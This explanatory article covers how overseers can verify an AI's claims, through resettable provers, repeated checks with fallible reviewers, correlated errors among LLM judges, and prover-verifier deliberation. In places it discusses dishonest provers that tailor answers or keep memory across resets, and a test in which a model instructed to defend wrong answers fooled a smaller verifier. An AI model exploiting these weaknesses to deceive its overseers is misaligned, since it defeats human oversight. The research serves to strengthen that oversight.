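|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, proof | Robust computation with d stages of questions | Of order σd/ε | Falls as σ grows, for all provers |
| Chen and colleagues, argument | Robust computation, secure hash | Of order 1/ε | Small only for provers with limited computing power |
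| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | Answers follow a low-degree polynomial, secure commitments | 1 | Small only for provers with limited computing power |
| Guan and colleagues | Robust computation, AI that the overseer can fully reset | (ln 6)/ε per run | 1/3 after one run and (1/3)^R after R runs, for all provers |

### What a reset replaces

Without resets or a hash, the overseer could hold the AI to fixed answers with a second AI that can't communicate with the first. It would also ask the second AI one of the questions, chosen at random, and reject if the two answers differed. But if the overseer asks 100 questions and the first AI tailors only one answer, the comparison may catch this only 1% of the time. For a soundness error of 1/3, the general bound for this method is about 0.993, whereas resetting the AI before every question keeps the error at 1/3.

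A reset also makes retries easier to control. Many practical systems use proofs without interaction, in which the prover derives the verifier's random questions from a hash of its own messages. A dishonest prover can then try different messages in private until it gets questions it can answer. Guan and colleagues compared their method with one such system, Flock, which guards against this by making cheating take about 2^128 units of work. With resets, the prover gets one attempt per run and the overseer sees it, so they considered a soundness error of about 2^(−40), or one in a trillion, sufficient. Their prover ran about twice as fast as Flock's, mainly because of this weaker requirement and because it no longer had to compute hashes. The overseer still has to count the attempts, since each one adds to the total chance of error.

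The guarantee fails if the AI can store any information that the reset doesn't erase. If it could write the first question to a file on another machine and read it after the reset, it could again adapt its second answer to the first. Guan and colleagues therefore require that the saved state include everything the AI can remember, even its random numbers. They also ignore the work of saving and restoring this state, although for a real model each reset means copying it.

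One test of the protocol used images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that sees only six pixels of an image at a time took the place of the human expert. The computation queried it on up to 67 million selections of pixels and reported whether a majority pointed to a given digit. To keep the soundness error below one in a trillion, the overseer had to query the classifier a median of 74 to 80 times, whatever the size of the computation. A dishonest prover would have had to misreport about 30% of the classifier's answers to change the result.

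Guan and colleagues selected fifty images for which the smallest version of the computation was correct and fairly robust, so the test doesn't show how common robustness is. They note that the overseer could have estimated a simple majority like this one with about as many questions and no prover. No people took part in the test, and the paper doesn't test the contract example or any other task with human judges.

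## What if the overseer's checks are themselves unreliable?

The error bounds for interactive proofs assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. A human overseer can misread a record or lose track of a long calculation, and a language model can miss an obvious mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their model of a person reviewing an AI's claims.

Suppose that a check, if carried out correctly, passes a false claim with probability at most s, and that the overseer carries it out correctly with probability at least r. The overseer catches a false claim whenever it makes no mistake and the correct check fails, which happens with probability at least r(1 − s). A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

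1 − r(1 − s)

This bound assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always passes a false claim. With s = 1/2 and r = 0.9, the bound is 0.55. The bounds for successive checks multiply as before, so a false claim passes all ten of ten checks with probability at most 0.55^10, or 0.25%, compared with 0.1% for an overseer that makes no mistakes.

A true claim can now fail because the overseer makes a mistake or because an honest AI gives a poor answer, for example by citing the wrong record. If the AI answers adequately with probability at least a, a true claim passes one check with probability at least ar and all k checks with probability at least (ar)^k.

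As in sequential repetition, the rounds need not be independent, but s, r and a must hold in every round, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. For false claims, r must also hold against an AI that gives accurate answers but arranges them so that the overseer is more likely to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks doesn't establish such a bound.

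### Why a review can be too short or too long

Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the overseer wants to limit both errors, the limit on accepting false claims sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on rejecting true claims sets a maximum.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a correct check has at most a 20% chance of passing a false claim, and the AI always answers adequately. The reviewer has a 98.5% chance of doing the first check correctly, and this chance falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. The reviewer wants to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and a true one at least 80% of the time.

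One check is too few, because a false claim could pass it with probability 21%. Two checks reduce this to 4.5%. With eleven checks, a true claim still passes with probability just over 80%, but a twelfth lowers the guarantee to 78%. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 therefore meets both targets, and the reviewer can choose which error to reduce more. With two checks, a true claim passes with probability at least 97%, while with eleven, a false claim passes with probability at most about one in 20 million.

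If r and a are the same in every round, the limits have a simple form. Let e be the largest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim and C the largest acceptable probability of rejecting a true one. The number of checks k must satisfy

ln(1/e) / ln(1/u) ≤ k ≤ ln(1/(1 − C)) / ln(1/(ar))

where u = 1 − r(1 − s). The table gives the limits for s = 1/2, a = 1, e = 5% and C = 20%.

| Probability of carrying out a check correctly | Fewest checks | Most checks | Workable lengths |
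|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 2 | None |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | None |
| 0.96 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 11 | 5 to 11 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 22 | 5 to 22 |

The overseer's reliability mostly affects the maximum number of times a check can be repeated, because a true claim has to pass every check and an unreliable overseer may wrongly reject it at any of them. The minimum number of repetitions needed to catch false claims hardly changes, because even an unreliable overseer catches many of them.

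When checks are weak, there is also no number of repetitions that keeps both errors low. For the conference schedule with 100 requirements, one random check may catch a conflict only 1% of the time. At r = 0.9, the reviewer would need 332 checks to bring the soundness error below 5%, and the guaranteed probability that a schedule without conflicts passes them all would be less than one in a trillion.

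The maximum exists because Zhang and colleagues' reviewer rejects a claim after a single failure. A threshold rule, which accepts a claim if enough checks pass, avoids this maximum. With s = 1/2 and r = 0.9, no number of checks works if every check must pass, but the overseer can run twelve checks and accept if at least ten pass. The overseer then accepts a false claim with probability at most 4.2% and rejects a true one with probability at most 11%.

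If a reviewer's total effort is fixed, adding checks also leaves less effort for each one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an assumed formula that relates effort to reliability. When the total effort rises from 20 to 180 units, the longest review that meets both targets grows from four checks to ten, while the shortest stays at two.

### The evidence score

If the checks are identical, the overseer can calculate in advance how many passes it needs. In practice, it may want to choose each check based on earlier answers, and some checks are stronger than others. Zhang and colleagues' protocol allows for this with a running evidence value, here called the score. The score starts at 1, and each pass divides it by that check's bound u instead of s, because the overseer can make mistakes. A failed check sets the score to 0 and ends the review. The overseer accepts the claim once the score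 reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which keeps the probability of accepting a false claim below 5%.

If s = 1/2 and r = 0.9, each pass multiplies the score by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Five passes bring it to 19.9, which is not enough, so the overseer needs a sixth. A stronger check with s = 0.1 has u = 0.19, and each pass multiplies the score by 5.3. Two strong passes are enough, and so is one strong pass with three ordinary ones.

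The overseer can stop as soon as the score reaches 20 because, for a false claim, the expected score never rises. Suppose the score is currently M. The next check passes with probability at most u. If it passes, the score becomes M/u, and if it fails, the score becomes 0. The expected new score is therefore at most u × M/u = M. The score starts at 1, so its expected value at the end of the review is at most 1. Because the review ends once the score reaches 20 and the score is never negative, a false claim reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, or 5%. The general form of this result is called Ville's inequality.

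The proof holds however the overseer chooses its checks, as long as it fixes the value of u before each one. The overseer cannot give an answer extra credit afterwards for being especially convincing. Clarifying questions do not change the score.

The overseer can still follow up on suspicious answers. Before each round, it can toss a coin the AI cannot see. If the coin lands heads, the overseer makes its usual random check, and if tails, it asks whatever it likes. Even if the free questions never catch anything, a check with s = 1/2 now passes a false claim with probability at most 3/4 when carried out correctly. With r = 0.9, the overseer needs twelve passes instead of six.

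### Five small checks or one large one

A check that would expose every error is only as reliable as the person who carries it out. If s = 0, the bound 1 − r(1 − s) becomes 1 − r, the probability that this person makes a mistake. Several weaker checks can together be more reliable if each is much easier to carry out.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a matrix product. The AI claims that A × B = C, where all three are 20-by-20 matrices and the arithmetic is modulo 101. The reviewer can multiply A by B and compare the result with C, or use a shortcut that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

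1. The reviewer picks a random list t of twenty zeros and ones.
2. The AI supplies B × t, then A times that result, and also C × t.
3. The reviewer recomputes the three lists with an arithmetic tool and passes the claim if the AI's answers are right and the last two lists agree.

If C is wrong, the difference between A × B and C has a nonzero entry, say in column 7. For any choice of the other nineteen digits of t, at most one of the two values of the seventh digit lets C pass. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

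Both reviews use the same total effort, and the targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Review | Bound on accepting a false claim | Lower bound on accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets. Four would leave a 6.5% chance of accepting a false claim, and six would lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim below 90%.

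The factor of 1/2 follows from algebra, but the human figures are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assign each task a "cognitive load" and use a formula to convert it into a reliability, without timing or testing anyone. The result depends on the load they chose for the full multiplication. If they had halved that load, the full multiplication would also have met both targets, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%. The example shows that splitting up a review can help, but not that it helps real people.

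### When a judge repeats its mistakes

In Zhang and colleagues' model, every check has a fresh chance of catching a false claim. Suppose instead that a judge has a blind spot, so that 10% of false claims always fool it, while the others pass each independent run half the time. Averaged over all false claims, the probability of passing one run is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, the same as for the overseer with s = 1/2 and r = 0.9. If a claim must pass every run to be accepted, repetition drives the overseer's error towards zero, but the judge's error never falls below 10%.

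| Passes required | Error if the average rate is multiplied | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

The first few repetitions remove most of the false claims that the judge can catch. After ten repetitions, 99% of the surviving false claims are ones that always fool the judge, so further repetitions remove almost no more.

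If false claim i passes each independent run with probability p(i), the error after k runs is the average of p(i)^k. For k > 1, this is larger than the k-th power of the average error rate unless all the p(i) are the same. Calculating the error from the average rate therefore makes repetition look more effective than it is when the judge accepts some false claims more often than others.

A dishonest prover can choose a claim from the 10%, so this judge's soundness error is 1 both before and after repetition. The product rule still holds, but it gives 1^k = 1.

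### Do different judges make different mistakes?

Asking several different models may not avoid this problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or a base architecture, and also when both were accurate.

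Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models that judge which of two responses is better. They calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two judges always err on the same items. Their main group consisted of five small open-weight models, each used with two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, which may sound low, but the effective number of independent judges is

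n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

and for n = 10 this gives about 3.5. The figure describes how much the group's average error rate varies by chance. Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs of responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

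If two judges each err with probability p, the probability that both err is p² plus the correlation between their errors times p(1 − p). With p = 8% and a correlation of 0.56, this is 4.8%, compared with 0.6% for independent judges. The second judge therefore errs in about 60% of the cases where the first does.

Changing the provider made little difference for these strong models. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. Between a strong model and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07. But a group of six strong and five small judges reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, less than the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small models' errors were more independent but also much more frequent.

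*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause is unclear. The judges may share habits from training, they may all read the grading rules more literally than the human raters do, or the raters may disagree among themselves.

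### Checking a mathematical proof again and again

Researchers already use the unanimity rule to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call it pessimistic verification. A language model checks a proof several times, and one reported error is enough to reject it. According to the paper, DeepSeek's systems for olympiad problems run 64 parallel checks on each candidate proof.

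The best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error, so it makes at most seven checks. In a test on 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded, a single check of the whole proof by GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct solutions and about 34% of the flawed ones. With up to seven checks, these figures fell to 85% and 18%.

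Seven independent checks with the original error rates would accept only 0.05% of the flawed solutions, but also only 55% of the correct ones. The comparison is rough because the later checks cover only parts of a proof, but it suggests that both kinds of mistake tend to recur on the same proofs. Repetition therefore catches fewer flawed proofs than it would if errors were independent, but it also rejects fewer correct ones.

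Majority voting had almost no effect in a preliminary test by Huang and colleagues. If every flawed proof had a 34% chance of passing each independent check, a majority vote over eleven checks would accept only 13% of them. But if a proof contains a subtle error that the model finds one time in five, a majority vote will nearly always accept it, while requiring all eleven independent checks to pass would accept it only 9% of the time.

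Human graders' mistakes caused some of the apparent false alarms. Huang and colleagues examined twenty proofs that the graders had marked as correct but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors, nine contained minor ones, and only two of the rejections were baseless. Of twenty such rejections by the much smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, eighteen were baseless.

Repeated checks also did not guarantee good proofs when a model used them to improve its own work. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 points when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs using twelve repeated checks per round, and 22 when it revised them using the method that divides proofs into parts.

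The limits are clearer for research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. The test compared direct checking with a method that first rewrites a proof as small modules. Each module contains its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them, and a model checks each one separately. Both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors, even after combining eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini.

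Barkallah and colleagues also used 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One direct check by GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors. Adding runs hardly changed this share, although three runs would miss only about 10% of the errors if each run independently had a 54% chance of finding each one. The modular method found 66% in one run and 71% after several. Changing how the model read the proof therefore helped more than repeating the direct check, although 24 errors are too few for a precise comparison.

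### Prover-verifier deliberation

In these tests, the model that checks a proof can't question the proof's author. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) let one language model question another to decide which answers to multiple-choice questions are reliable enough to report. This protocol is called prover-verifier deliberation.

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short argument.
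2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again.
4. If the verifier has not accepted after twelve turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. It can withhold other answers or pass them to a stronger model or a person. Coverage is the share of questions for which it reports an answer, and precision is the share of reported answers that are correct.

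Sedoc and colleagues tested the protocol on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge. In most prover-verifier pairs, the verifier was the smaller model.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Coverage | Precision | Correct among the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
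| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

High precision alone doesn't show that the verifier can tell correct answers from wrong ones. The Gemini pair reached 97.3% precision, but 90.7% of the answers its verifier rejected were also correct. With GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier and up to six attempts per question, precision stayed the same, coverage rose to 75%, and the share of rejected answers that were correct fell to 80%. This took about 29 model calls per question instead of four.

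A simpler method is to ask Sonnet each question eight times and report only unanimous answers. On GPQA Diamond, its coverage was 72% and its precision was 91.5%, compared with 84.2% precision for deliberation with Haiku, but it took eight calls instead of about three. When Sedoc and colleagues told Haiku to begin with a challenge, the precision of deliberation rose to 89.9% and its coverage fell to 65%. On 107 questions, Sonnet's eight answers were unanimous and Haiku also accepted them. Of these, 96.3% were correct, so the two methods seem to miss partly different errors.

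On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest, though the uncertainty interval that Zhang and colleagues later calculated just includes zero. At best, then, Haiku's verdicts were uninformative on these questions. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all.

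### Why these rates are not soundness errors

Precision depends on both the verifier and the share of the prover's initial answers that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often the verifier accepted wrong and right initial answers. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted without change 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong answers (14.9%) and 101 of its 151 right ones (66.9%). These counts give a precision of 93.5% and a coverage of 55%, which differ from the May paper's figures for the same pair. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong answers and 25.0% of the right ones, so there is no positive gap for repetition to widen.

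The 14.9% is closer to a soundness error, but it is still an average over 47 wrong answers. If every wrong answer had a 14.9% chance of passing an independent review, requiring two passes would reduce the error to 2.2%. If the same seven answers passed every time, it would stay at 14.9%. With only one run per question, it's impossible to tell these cases apart.

The prover in these runs was also trying to answer correctly, but a soundness bound must cover deceptive provers too. Zhang and colleagues therefore told Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a sustained, convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), though the difference could be due to chance. A prover that used another strategy or chose which questions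 to lie about might succeed more often.

Sedoc and colleagues do not claim formal soundness, and they assume the prover defends the answer it honestly considers best. Haiku chooses its own questions and may accept an answer without asking any. In a Freivalds check, by contrast, the reviewer must draw a random list, and it follows from algebra that any wrong product the AI submits has at most a 1/2 chance of passing.
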